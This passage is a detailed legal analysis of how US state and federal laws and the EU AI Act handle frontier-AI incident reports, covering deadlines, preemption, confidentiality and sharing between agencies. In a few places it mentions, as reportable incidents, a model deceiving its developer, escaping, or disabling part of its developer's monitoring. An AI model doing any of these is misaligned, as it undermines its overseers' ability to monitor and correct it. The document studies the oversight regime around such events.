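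Illinois would have had the same objection to the deadline, even though the draft's audits fit the Illinois clause better than the FRONTIER Act's do. Under the draft, a licensed outside organization would audit compliance with the entire transparency section, which probably contains the incident-reporting duty. So a developer could have declared its intent to use the federal standard in California while still sending a separate, earlier report to each of the other two states.

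The draft's coverage is narrower in one respect, because it applies only to frontier developers with more than $50 million in annual revenue, while the state duties to report incidents have no revenue minimum. A new company that trained a frontier model with investors' money before selling anything would have to report incidents only to the states.

Another House bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477), would need the same state-by-state comparison if Congress enacted it. No state agency can designate it before then.

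### The Accord, the testing agreements and the cyber rules

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). These commitments concern how companies supervise themselves, so Cal OES would find little in them to compare with a rule on reporting incidents within 15 days. The Accord is also hard to classify as a federal law, regulation or guidance document, because nobody can enforce its promises in court.

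A federal agency could change this by publishing guidance that turned the promises into recommendations on reporting. California and New York could then consider designating the guidance, but Illinois probably could not because of its audit condition.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, has had voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements let government researchers test models before release. State agencies cannot designate these agreements, because they are contracts, but guidance from the Center would be eligible. The June draft would have directed the Center to develop "guidelines, best practices, and voluntary standards" for AI security. The FRONTIER Act instead gives most of the work to the new Under Secretary and never mentions the Center, according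 to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong.

Federal cybersecurity law comes closer on timing. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 gives covered companies 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), though the duty starts only when the agency's final rule takes effect. A theft of model weights might well count as such an incident, but a model deceiving its developer usually would not. The law would probably also fail California's purpose test, because Congress wrote it to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks in general. The Securities and Exchange Commission requires public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident to investors within four business days of deciding that it is material, and the Commission publishes those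 disclosures.

| Federal candidate | Events covered | Deadline | Recipient | Binding | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | All four state triggers, with no injury condition for theft or loss of control | 72 hours | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Yes, if enacted | Passes in California and New York; arguable in Illinois |
| June draft | Theft of weights, loss of control, failed safeguards | Apparently 15 days | Probably the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Yes, if enacted | Could pass in California; fails in New York and Illinois |
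| White House Accord | No comparable list | None comparable | None comparable | No | Fails in all three |
| Agreements with the Center | Set by contract, mainly model testing | Set by contract | The Center | Only between the parties | Fails in all three |
| 2022 cyber-incident law | Substantial cyber incidents | 72 hours | CISA | Once the final rule takes effect | Probably fails in all three |

### What H.R. 9925 would take from the states

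The strongest candidate in the table might never need a designation, because section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would preempt state law. Under that section, no state may "adopt or enforce" a requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. Incident reporting includes any report a developer makes to a state about stolen weights, loss of control, failed safeguards or other events that bear on a model's potential for catastrophic harm.

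The bill doesn't define "new", and whether the deference clauses still work could depend on what it means. If an obligation is new only when a state creates it after Congress acts, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois Act would survive. Their agencies could designate the federal standard and developers could declare their intent to follow it, as the drafters planned. The argument for this reading is that courts try to give every word some effect, and "new" would otherwise add nothing to the sentence.

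The sponsors evidently intended a wider reading. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the provision as "aimed at closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and names all three. The ban on enforcing state requirements, as well as adopting them, also supports this reading. A court would give most weight to the bill's text and would not be bound by a summary from one sponsor's office. Still, the summary would be useful evidence for a developer that wanted to stop reporting to a state.

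On the wider reading, preemption would make the clauses moot. A developer that owed California no incident report would have no reason to declare that it would meet that duty by following a federal standard. California also could not treat a missed federal deadline as a violation of state law, since that liability is a state obligation concerning incident reports. New York would lose the copies its clause requires, because a duty to send them to the DFS office is a duty to report to a state. The states would have to rely on what the federal government shared, including through a provision that lets state attorneys general opt in to receive reports.

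Section 9 would also preempt the requirement to send states internal-use summaries, which the California and New York clauses leave in place, because it covers disclosures to a state about testing and managing catastrophic risk. Large developers would send similar summaries to the Under Secretary every three months. State whistleblower protections would probably remain in force, because a ban on punishing employees falls outside the three preempted areas. That could be important because the bill has no whistleblower protection of its own, an omission that *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong essay, criticizes.

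Section 9 also has no delayed start, so preemption would begin when the bill became law. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the channels for incident reports and internal-use summaries, and developers would have a year to publish their safety frameworks. If "new" has the wider meaning, the states could lose their reports up to six months before the federal government was ready to receive any. Congress could easily fix this by delaying section 9 until the federal channels opened.

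The June draft would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), while H.R. 9925 has no time limit. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override the Illinois frontier law and similar statutes, but the draft's own heading, "Federalization of State laws regulating artificial intelligence model development", suggests that such laws were among its main targets. H.R. 9925's preemption covers fewer subjects. In a release reposted by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of the AI auditing group AVERI praised the "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" but still wanted changes. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation took a similar view in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical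 Changes* (2026).

### What a federal floor would leave

On November 19, 2026, Trahan released a new summary of the bill that replaces the ban on state obligations with "floor preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). State laws more protective than the federal law would remain in force, but it would override weaker ones. She had not released the full text by the end of November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the rewrite would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

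Under a federal floor, the deference clauses would have an effect only where the state's duty survived, which is uncertain for incident reporting. California's duty is weaker than the one in the FRONTIER Act as introduced on both main points. It allows 15 days to report where the bill allows 72 hours, and it requires an injury before a developer must report stolen weights. New York and Illinois match the federal deadline but have the same injury condition. If a court compared the laws provision by provision, it could find that all three states' incident-reporting duties fell below the floor.

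States could answer that a duty to report to a state office as well as to the federal government is more protective because it gives the public a second set of regulators. A court might accept that even if the state's list of incidents is shorter. It might also compare each law as a whole. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would decide whether a state law is "more protective", and the published outline of the rewrite seems to leave that open.

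States could also raise their own standards. Suppose New York removed the injury condition and shortened its deadline to 48 hours. Its duty would clearly survive a 72-hour federal floor. A developer could use the federal route only if the DFS office found 72 hours substantially equivalent to 48, which is arguable. If New York shortened the deadline to 12 hours, the DFS office could hardly designate the federal standard. The deference clause would be most useful for a state law slightly stricter than the federal one. Much stricter laws would survive preemption, but developers would have to file two reports.

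If a developer used the clause under a federal floor, the federal government could seek a penalty for a late report, and the state could treat the same lapse as a violation of its own Act. Full preemption would remove the risk of state enforcement, which is one reason a company might prefer it even to a floor with generous deference.

### Attempts at preemption without a statute

President Trump tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order directed the Attorney General to form an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. It also told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. If the Commission adopted a standard within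 its legal powers, that standard could preempt conflicting state laws. Cal OES and the DFS office could also consider designating it, since it would be a federal regulation.

The order does not itself displace SB 53 or any other state statute, because an order addressed to federal agencies cannot repeal a state law. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, wrote days after the signing that the president lacks authority to eliminate state laws. The Task Force has to persuade a court that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or with a federal statute. Until the Task Force wins, a developer still has to report.

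The Federal Trade Commission offered another theory in July 2026. Broadband Breakfast reported that the Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the Commission has no power to preempt state law. The theory remains untested because Colorado's legislature had already replaced its Act in May, before any court ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. It would be harder to apply to incident reports, because no federal scheme yet specifies when frontier developers must file them.

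Political pressure may have done more than litigation to block state AI laws. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a frontier AI bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia. The bill would have required large developers to report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter may not have been the only reason it failed.

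### The argument over one national standard

According to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Matt Schruers argued at a panel in Washington on December 1 that companies need one consistent standard across all 50 states. Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, said that differing state definitions create uncertainty and burden smaller businesses most. If a model escaped, its developer would have to work out which states' triggers it had met and when each deadline began, while its engineers were busy containing the model.

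The three existing laws are a fairly weak example of this problem. They share most of their wording, and a developer can satisfy all of them by meeting the shortest reporting deadline and sending each office much the same account. Schruers took his example of conflicting duties from online safety, where some laws require companies to verify users' ages and also restrict the data needed to do it. The frontier laws don't create that kind of conflict. They also apply only to companies training models with more than 10^26 operations, so small businesses have little to fear from them.

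CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws of every kind, so it provides very little evidence about the cost of incident reports from a few developers.

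The industry's argument is stronger when applied to the future. By CCIA's count, states introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. If 20 states eventually had frontier laws, each with its own triggers and report form, complying with them all would be much harder than complying with three nearly identical laws. Deference clauses could reduce that burden, but only in states that adopted them and found the same federal standard acceptable. Two states with identical clauses could easily disagree about whether a standard is acceptable, as the June draft shows.

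Fiefia, on the same panel, defended state laws as experiments Congress can learn from, and pointed out that states acted because Congress had not. He objected to a three-year freeze on state laws, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI". Keith attributes that freeze to the FRONTIER Act, but it comes from the June draft. Fiefia's objection applies more strongly to H.R. 9925, whose preemption never expires. Fiefia was also one of 203 state lawmakers who warned in June that technology companies would use the draft's preemption clause to challenge state measures in court.

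Supporters of a national law can reply that the FRONTIER Act would require more on incidents than any of the three states does. Fiefia himself accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which fairly describes what these reports cover, though his Utah bill would have sent incident reports to a state office. A single federal office would also see incidents from every developer and might notice a pattern that a state would miss.

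But a federal definition that is good today could become inadequate. Although the Under Secretary could require more information in each report, the bill gives her no power to add a fifth kind of incident to the four that must be reported. If models began to fail in a way those four did not cover, developers would have no duty to report it until Congress amended the Act, and on the wider reading of section 9, states could not impose that duty themselves. California's experience with the Hugging Face attack suggests that such gaps can appear within months of a law taking effect.

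Federal capacity is another worry. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* doubts that a new office in the Commerce Department would work better than the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which it describes as short of money and talent. The center also recently lost two senior figures, Chris Fall and Paul Christiano. *Congress moves at tech pace* questions whether it is wise to displace named state laws with a federal one that might not survive review in court. Both are opinion pieces, and a new law could bring new money. A simple remedy for the concern about court review is to let the state duties revive if a court strikes down the federal ones.

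Butler proposed a compromise in which Congress would match the strongest state protections and otherwise rely on ordinary conflict preemption, which displaces a state rule only if a company cannot obey both laws or the state rule obstructs the federal law's purpose. This would preserve nearly all state reporting, because a developer can normally send two reports about one incident. It would not give Schruers the single filing he wants. State deference clauses could do that without preemption, and under New York's copy rule the state would keep its access to the reports. For incident reporting, deference seems better than full preemption, as long as the federal standard is at least as strict as the state's and the number of differing state laws stays small.

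### Congress after the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with majorities that Lau and colleagues put at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Politico reported that Trahan might advance her rewrite without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. She would have to start again in any case, because any bill the current Congress has not passed lapses when its term ends on January 3, 2027.

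A Democratic House could probably pass a federal floor without Republican votes. In the Senate, 56 votes would be four short of the 60 normally needed to end debate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Trump has not vetoed such a bill, but in March the White House called for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which is very different from a floor that lets stricter state laws stand. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees support in both parties for rules on frontier models but considers their scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

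The House has a new bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, chaired by two Democrats and a Republican, which plans to help write AI bills and to inform Congress when AI systems malfunction. A compromise might combine the FRONTIER Act's broader incident definition with some limit on new state laws, but each side would have to give up something it has publicly asked for. The reporting duties in New York and Illinois begin on January 1, 2027, two days before the new Congress's term starts, so developers will have to start complying with them whatever Congress does next.

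## How state and federal agencies pass reports to one another

California, New York and Illinois each allow a state office that holds a confidential report to send it to other public bodies without the developer's consent, but none requires the office to do so. The three laws differ on which documents the office may send, who may receive them, and how carefully it must consider confidentiality first. Once a copy leaves the state, its protection depends mostly on the disclosure law that binds the recipient.

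### Which documents an office may send

In California, the Attorney General or Cal OES may transmit reports of critical safety incidents and reports from whistleblowing employees to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". The clause names no particular federal body, so Cal OES could choose the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the FBI or a committee of Congress.

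California's clause does not mention internal-use summaries. A developer could argue that the Legislature withheld permission to send them by listing only two other kinds of document. This is probably the better reading, because the same section requires Cal OES to restrict the summaries to personnel with a specific need to know. However, the clause does not expressly ban sharing them, and "personnel" is not limited to Cal OES's own staff, so Cal OES might claim that it could show a summary to an expert at another agency who needed to see it.

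The Illinois General Assembly copied California's list of recipients, substituting its own name for the Legislature's, but authorized sending them only incident reports, not summaries or employee reports. Omitting summaries has less effect within the state government than it seems to. Developers send summaries only to the emergency agency, but the Act requires both the agency and the Attorney General to restrict access to them, so legislators apparently expected both offices to hold copies.

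New York's clause is broader. The New York State Legislature's *Reporting* (2026), section 1422 of the General Business Law, lets the DFS office send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities". Of the three states, only New York expressly allows its office to share summaries, which may describe dangerous abilities in models that the public has never used. The DFS office must also consider sending both types of document to the state Attorney General, who can sue for penalties.

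California's Attorney General enforces the state's frontier AI law, but developers send their incident reports only to Cal OES, which has no duty to consider forwarding them. Cal OES could forward them to the Attorney General's office by treating it as an appropriate state agency.

### Whether the clauses reach other states and foreign governments

None of the three clauses mentions other states or foreign governments. The California and Illinois clauses plainly include the federal government in their lists of permitted recipients and leave out foreign regulators. Whether the lists cover other states is less clear. Cal OES could argue that New York's DFS office qualifies because it is literally a "state agency", but the phrase follows references to California's own Legislature and Governor, and California statutes normally use it for California agencies. The Illinois text more clearly excludes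 other states' agencies because it capitalizes "State", which means Illinois throughout the Act.

New York's phrase "governmental entity" could cover almost any public body. The New York State Legislature's *Definitions* (2026) leaves it undefined, and its ordinary meaning includes Cal OES, the US Commerce Department and the European Commission. Lawmakers copied much of California's SB 53 but replaced its closed list, which suggests they wanted a broader term. The factors they gave the DFS office to consider also include the need to coordinate with "other governmental agencies or other entities", which suggests the same.

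One can reasonably argue for a narrower reading, in which lawmakers meant only recipients in New York. The same subdivision exempts transmitted reports from New York's Freedom of Information Law, which binds only New York bodies. That law also uses "governmental entity" in its definition of an agency, where the term means a body that works for the state or its municipalities.

The broad reading seems more likely for federal agencies and other states. It is less certain for foreign governments, since lawmakers who meant to send security-sensitive documents abroad would probably have mentioned it. The Department of Financial Services already deals with foreign regulators because it supervises the New York branches of foreign banks, but it does so under banking law.

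The DFS office could settle much of this by regulation. Under the New York State Legislature's *Rulemaking authority* (2026), it may adopt rules to implement the article as needed. It could list the governments it considers eligible and require each to sign a confidentiality arrangement. The same provision lets the office consider new reporting requirements on "sharing plans and protocols". That phrase probably means that developers would share their own plans with the office, though it could refer to plans for sharing reports between agencies.

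| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may send | Attorney General or Cal OES | DFS office | Attorney General or emergency agency |
| Incident reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internal-use summaries | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |
| Employee reports | Yes | The Act has no channel for them | Not listed |
| To the federal government | Yes, plainly | Yes, on the ordinary meaning | Yes, plainly |
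| To other states | Probably not (inference) | Probably (inference) | Almost certainly not (inference) |
| To foreign governments | Not listed | Possibly (inference) | Not listed |
| Secrecy and security risks | Must "strongly consider" | "May consider" | Must "strongly consider" |

A closed list of permitted recipients controls only the first transfer. If Cal OES sent an incident report to a federal agency, nothing in California's clause would stop that agency from giving it to another state or an allied government. None of the three laws requires the sending office to obtain a confidentiality arrangement or limit how the recipient uses the report, though an office could choose to insist on either before sending anything.

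### How much weight secrecy must get

In California and Illinois, an office must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security before it sends a report. It may still send the report, and it could reduce the risks by removing the most sensitive technical passages or using a secure channel.

A developer would find it hard to enforce the duty to consider the risks of a transfer. It could perhaps ask a court to find that Cal OES had ignored the risks altogether, but the statute does not specify how great a risk must be to prevent a transfer. The developer might also never learn of the transfer, since none of the states requires its office to notify developers. The offices do not have to include the number of transfers in their annual public accounts, so the public may not know how often they use the power.

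New York's DFS office "may consider" the same four risks "at its discretion", so it may also disregard them. Its clause separately lists factors for deciding whether to transmit: the severity of the incident, continuing risks, legal obligations, the need to coordinate, and the availability of information. Most of these are reasons to share. A developer whose summary described a serious weakness in an unreleased model would have little basis in the Act for objecting to the summary's transfer.

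All three lists of risks omit the danger of exposing an employee. This matters most in California, where the Attorney General may share reports from employees. Only a few people at a company may know the details in such a report, so a recipient could identify its author even after the state had removed the name. The Attorney General can consider this risk, but the clause does not require it.

### A copy that moves within or between states

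New York's exemption for transmitted reports protects them within the state. If the DFS office sends an incident report to the New York Attorney General, a journalist cannot use the Freedom of Information Law to get it from either office.

California's exemption covers an incident report "submitted to the Office of Emergency Services". This wording doesn't limit who holds the report, so a copy at another California agency should stay exempt. California's Public Records Act also lets an agency share an exempt record with another government agency that agrees to keep it confidential, without losing the right to withhold it from the public. The state Legislature may also receive the report, but a separate open-records law governs its files. That law has an exception for records exempt under other state law, which would probably cover the report.

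The protection is weaker if one state sends a report to another. If the DFS office sent Cal OES an internal-use summary, New York's exemption would not apply in California. California's exemption covers summaries that developers submit under California's Act, and this one would have come from a New York agency under New York's Act. Cal OES would have to rely on other grounds, such as the protection for trade secrets or official information, which usually require a judgment about each document.

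A large developer will often have sent a similar summary directly to Cal OES, and California's exemption would cover that version. The problem is more serious if the receiving state has no frontier AI law and therefore no specific exemption.

### What the federal Freedom of Information Act protects

A federal agency must release a record to anyone who requests it unless one of nine exemptions in the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) applies. One exemption covers records that another statute makes confidential, but the statute has to be federal. A California or New York law that exempts a report from state disclosure therefore gives a federal agency no ground for withholding its copy. (Congress is outside FOIA, so a copy sent to a congressional committee would be subject to the committee's own rules.)

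Exemption 4 is the exemption most likely to help. It covers trade secrets, as well as privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from a person. Companies and state governments both count as persons, so a report that comes through Cal OES would normally meet the requirement that the information come from a person.

Technical detail about a model or its monitoring should usually count as commercial, because the developer sells access to the model and rivals could use the information. The fact that an incident occurred is less clearly commercial. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that information does not become commercial merely because its release would hurt a company's business, so the risk of embarrassment or even lost customers might not be enough to make that fact commercial.

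The leading case on confidentiality is *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. In 2019, the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether the assurance is necessary. A developer that reported to Cal OES got its assurance from California, and a requester could argue that the federal agency never gave one. Cal OES could largely remove this doubt by getting a written promise of confidentiality from the agency before sending the report.

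If Cal OES forwards a report to the Commerce Department about a model that disabled part of its developer's monitoring, a newspaper could request the report from the department. The department could probably withhold the description of how the model did it. But FOIA requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, so the newspaper might receive the date of the incident and the developer's name. Cal OES would have released none of the report, because California's exemption covers all of it.

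The developer would have some chance to object to the release of a forwarded report. Under an executive order of 1987, federal agencies generally notify the "submitter" of confidential commercial information before releasing it, and the submitter can then object or sue. The order expressly counts state governments as submitters, so the Commerce Department might notify Cal OES and leave it to decide whether to tell the developer. Some federal agencies, including the Justice Department, also count anyone who provided the information indirectly, which would help the developer. A federal criminal law forbids officials to disclose trade secrets without legal authority.

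Other exemptions could apply in particular cases. An agency can withhold properly classified information, and the FBI could withhold a report if its release would interfere with an investigation. None of these exemptions protects reports as fully as the state exemptions do. A routine transfer to a civilian agency may well carry a greater risk of disclosure for developers than a transfer to the FBI.

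### The wrong section number in New York

New York's exemption for internal-use summaries mistakenly cites section 1421 instead of section 1422. This error has an odd effect when the DFS office sends a summary to another agency, because section 1421 covers documents that developers publish on their own websites (New York State Legislature, *Transparency requirements*, 2026). The same wrong number appears in the amending bill, A. 9449, on the New York State Senate website, so the error did not come from transcribing the enacted law.

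Read literally, the exemption would protect only documents that anyone can already download. This is the strongest argument for a court to read "1421" as "1422", because courts try to avoid readings that leave a provision without effect. Section 1421 does mention internal use, which a defender of the literal text could cite. It requires a developer's published framework to explain how the developer manages the risk from internal use, and it lets the developer redact the published version. But it never requires anyone to send the unredacted version to the DFS office, so the exemption would still have almost no effect.

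Until lawmakers correct the section number, a copy that the DFS office has sent elsewhere in New York may be better protected from disclosure than the original. The exemption for transmitted documents covers "any report" that the office sends to another governmental entity, without citing section 1421. The clause distinguishes between "reports" and "summaries" in the sentences just before, so a requester could argue that only incident reports qualify. But elsewhere in section 1422, the word "reports" clearly includes the summaries. If it does here too, the Attorney General could refuse to release a summary while the DFS office struggled to justify withholding the same document, so a requester would naturally go to the DFS office.

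Illinois made a similar mistake. Its exemption for employee reports cites section 30 of the Act, which covers how the Act's duties relate to other laws, instead of section 20, which contains the whistleblower provisions. The exemptions for incident reports and internal-use summaries do not have this problem.

### Federal reports for state attorneys general

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would let reports pass from the federal government to the states. Under section 4(i), any state attorney general could opt in to receive reports that reach the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, even if the state has no frontier AI law of its own. This right would cover incident reports, including those from members of the public, and the quarterly internal-use summaries.

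A second opt-in, in section 5(k), covers reports by independent verification organizations, which are outside assessors that the Under Secretary would license. Only "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months, would have to hire one. The assessor would report at least every six months, and also if an earlier favorable finding no longer held.

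The House bill is unclear about which version of these assessments the states would see. Section 5(k) lets them receive the unredacted reports that assessors send to the Under Secretary. But section 5(j) requires developers to send a redacted copy to state attorneys general who have opted in, which would be pointless if they already had the full one. The bill also gives the Under Secretary and the US Attorney General, but not state attorneys general, access to unredacted reports on request. A cautious Under Secretary could cite these clauses to justify sending the states only the redacted version.

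The opt-in might also never start. Under section 3(e), the Under Secretary "may" write regulations on how attorneys general opt in and how the office securely sends them reports, and the opt-in operates "pursuant to" those regulations. The bill sets 180-day deadlines for several other rules but none for this one. An attorney general could argue that Congress had granted the right directly and left only the procedure to the Under Secretary. Still, without regulations, any gap that preemption leaves in states' access to reports might last indefinitely. Congress could fix this by changing "may" to "shall" and adding a deadline.

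Even if the opt-in works, it could be slower than New York's rule that copies be sent simultaneously, because the bill sets no deadline for the Under Secretary to forward a report.

A state attorney general who opts in also gains the power to enforce the federal law. If a developer reported an incident late, the state could seek a federal civil penalty or an injunction. It would normally have to notify federal officials before filing, and the US Attorney General could intervene. The state could not sue if the federal government had already sued over the same violation, and the state's case would pause if the federal government sued later. The enforcement power is a strong reason to opt in, because without it an attorney general could do little about a late report if the state's own reporting duty no longer existed.

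The bill does very little to protect the states' copies. It exempts assessment reports from FOIA, but that exemption applies to material disclosed to the Under Secretary and does not override state records laws. It creates no FOIA exemption for incident reports or internal-use summaries, so even the federal copies would depend on Exemption 4 and the other general exemptions. It requires the Under Secretary to limit access to people with a specific need to know, but that duty does not extend to the staff of a state attorney general.

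Existing state exemptions would fit these copies poorly. California's exemption covers incident reports submitted to Cal OES, and New York's covers documents that the DFS office received or transmitted. Neither covers a report that a developer sent to the federal government, which then passed it to a state attorney general. The attorney general could often rely on exemptions for investigative files, at least while an investigation was open. States could also amend their records laws, because the bill's preemption clause concerns developers' obligations and would not prevent a state from protecting its own files.

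Cal OES, the DFS office and the Illinois emergency agency could not opt in, although the states chose them to review incidents. They would depend on their attorneys general for reports. The California and Illinois clauses let the attorney general send incident reports to appropriate state agencies, and both are broad enough to cover a report that came from the federal government. New York's clause lets only the DFS office transmit reports, so the Attorney General there would need some other authority to send reports back to that office.

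## How confidential information moves within the European Union

In the European Union, developers send most confidential reports on frontier models to the AI Office in Brussels, and authorities in the 27 member states see them only where the AI Act provides for it. The main provisions are Articles 55, 75 and 78. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments that entered into force on July 27, rewrote much of Article 75 but did not change Article 78, on confidentiality, or Articles 88 to 94, on the Commission's powers over developers of general-purpose models.

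### Who supervises models and who supervises products

The Act distinguishes a general-purpose AI model from an AI system, which is a product such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. The AI Office alone supervises the models. Since August 2026 it has also been the sole supervisor of most systems that a developer builds on its own model, and of systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National market surveillance authorities supervise most other systems.

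A national authority can be responsible for a product without having the evidence about the model inside it. Suppose a Spanish company sells hiring software built on an American developer's model, and the software seems to mark down applicants with foreign names. The Spanish authority supervises the software, but the developer's tests of the model may be in files that only the AI Office holds.

### When incident reports reach national authorities

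Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "and, as appropriate, to national competent authorities". The Omnibus appears not to have changed this wording. Neither the Act nor the Code of Practice specifies when a national report is appropriate. The natural reading is that the developer should notify a national authority of an incident that did harm in its country or involved a product it supervises. If attackers used a model to shut down a Polish power station, the developer should probably report to the Polish authority too. But the developer makes the initial decision about whether a national report is appropriate, and a developer that told only the AI Office would have a plausible defense.

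No similar rule covers Model Reports, which go to the AI Office alone.

The Omnibus added a firmer duty for some "high-risk" systems, the Act's term for those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, policing and medical devices. Under the new Article 75(1a), the provider of a high-risk system that the AI Office supervises must report serious incidents to the AI Office, which must "promptly transmit the relevant information" to the national authority where the provider or its legal representative is situated. The harm may have occurred elsewhere. If an American developer with a representative in Ireland sold hiring software that discriminated against applicants in Italy, the AI Office would have to inform the Irish authority. It could also inform the Italian one, but Article 75(1a) doesn't require it to.

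Outsiders can submit complaints through the AI Office's online tool, and the Office may also forward these to a national authority, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Complainants have to identify themselves, so a forwarded complaint could include their name. The tool does not accept complaints about a model developer's own duties. Employees can raise those through a separate, anonymous whistleblower channel, and companies that build on the model can use another.

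### How a national authority asks for information about a model

Article 75(3) is the main way for a national authority to get information from the AI Office's files. The authority may send the AI Office a reasoned request if it cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it cannot get certain information about the underlying model, despite having made "all appropriate efforts" to do so. The AI Office must then supply whatever information it considers relevant to whether the system complies, without delay and within 30 days at most.

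In the hiring example, the Spanish authority would first ask the software company and probably the developer. If both refused and the authority wrote to the AI Office on March 1, 2028, the AI Office would have to answer by March 31. It could send the pages on bias from a Model Report and hold back those on biological weapons. If it did not have the tests, it could demand them from the developer, but Article 75(3) does not pause the 30-day deadline while the developer replies.

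The deadline is not absolute, because Article 75(3) also applies the mutual-assistance rules of the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, with any necessary changes. Those rules let an authority refuse a request that is poorly substantiated or that would seriously impair its own work. The AI Office might rely on them when it is short of staff.

Article 77, as amended, lets national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, request documents from the market surveillance authority when they need them for their work. A Spanish equality body could therefore ask for the bias tests too, but it would have to keep them confidential under Article 78.

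The Omnibus left the wording of Article 75(3) unchanged but postponed the rules on high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for systems in regulated products. Until those rules apply, a system can hardly breach them, so an authority has very little to investigate under Article 75(3).

National authorities have two other routes, neither of which guarantees them any documents. Under Article 88(2), an authority may ask the Commission to use its powers over a model developer. This route isn't limited to high-risk systems, but the Commission has no deadline and no duty to pass on what it learns. Under the new Article 75(2a), an authority may ask the AI Office to look into a suspected infringement involving a system the AI Office supervises. The AI Office has four months to say whether it will act, and it must leave confidential information out of its later updates.

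| Route | What starts it | What the national authority gets | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 55 | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | A report from the developer, "as appropriate" | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Article 75(1a) | Serious incident involving a high-risk system under the AI Office | Relevant information from the AI Office | Promptly |
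| Article 75(2a) | Suspected infringement involving a system under the AI Office | A decision on whether to act, then non-confidential updates | Four months for the decision |
| Article 75(3) | Missing model information blocks an investigation of a high-risk system | What the AI Office considers relevant | 30 days |
| Article 88(2) | The authority needs help with its tasks | Nothing guaranteed | None |

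### What the scientific panel can see

The AI Office and the national authorities can draw on a panel of independent experts. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that 60 experts have been appointed. They have no general right to read developers' reports. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". It can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer, and the Commission may do so if the panel needs the information for its tasks. Article 91(3) doesn't expressly require the Commission to share the answer with the panel, but the request would serve little purpose if it didn't.

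Experts get much more access to a model when the Commission appoints them to evaluate it. Under Article 92, the Commission may request access to the model, including its source code, and may have panel members carry out the evaluation on its behalf. Member states may also hire panel members for their own enforcement work. An expert could therefore study a developer's model for the AI Office one month and advise a national authority on a product built on that model the next. Article 78 requires the expert to keep information confidential in both roles, but the expert will still remember what they learned in the first. The authorities would therefore need to decide in advance what information from one role the expert may use in the other.

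When an alert leads the AI Office to request information or evaluate a model, the Office must inform the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where every member state has a representative. National governments would then know that the Office was examining a model but would not necessarily see any of the developer's documents.

### What Article 78 protects

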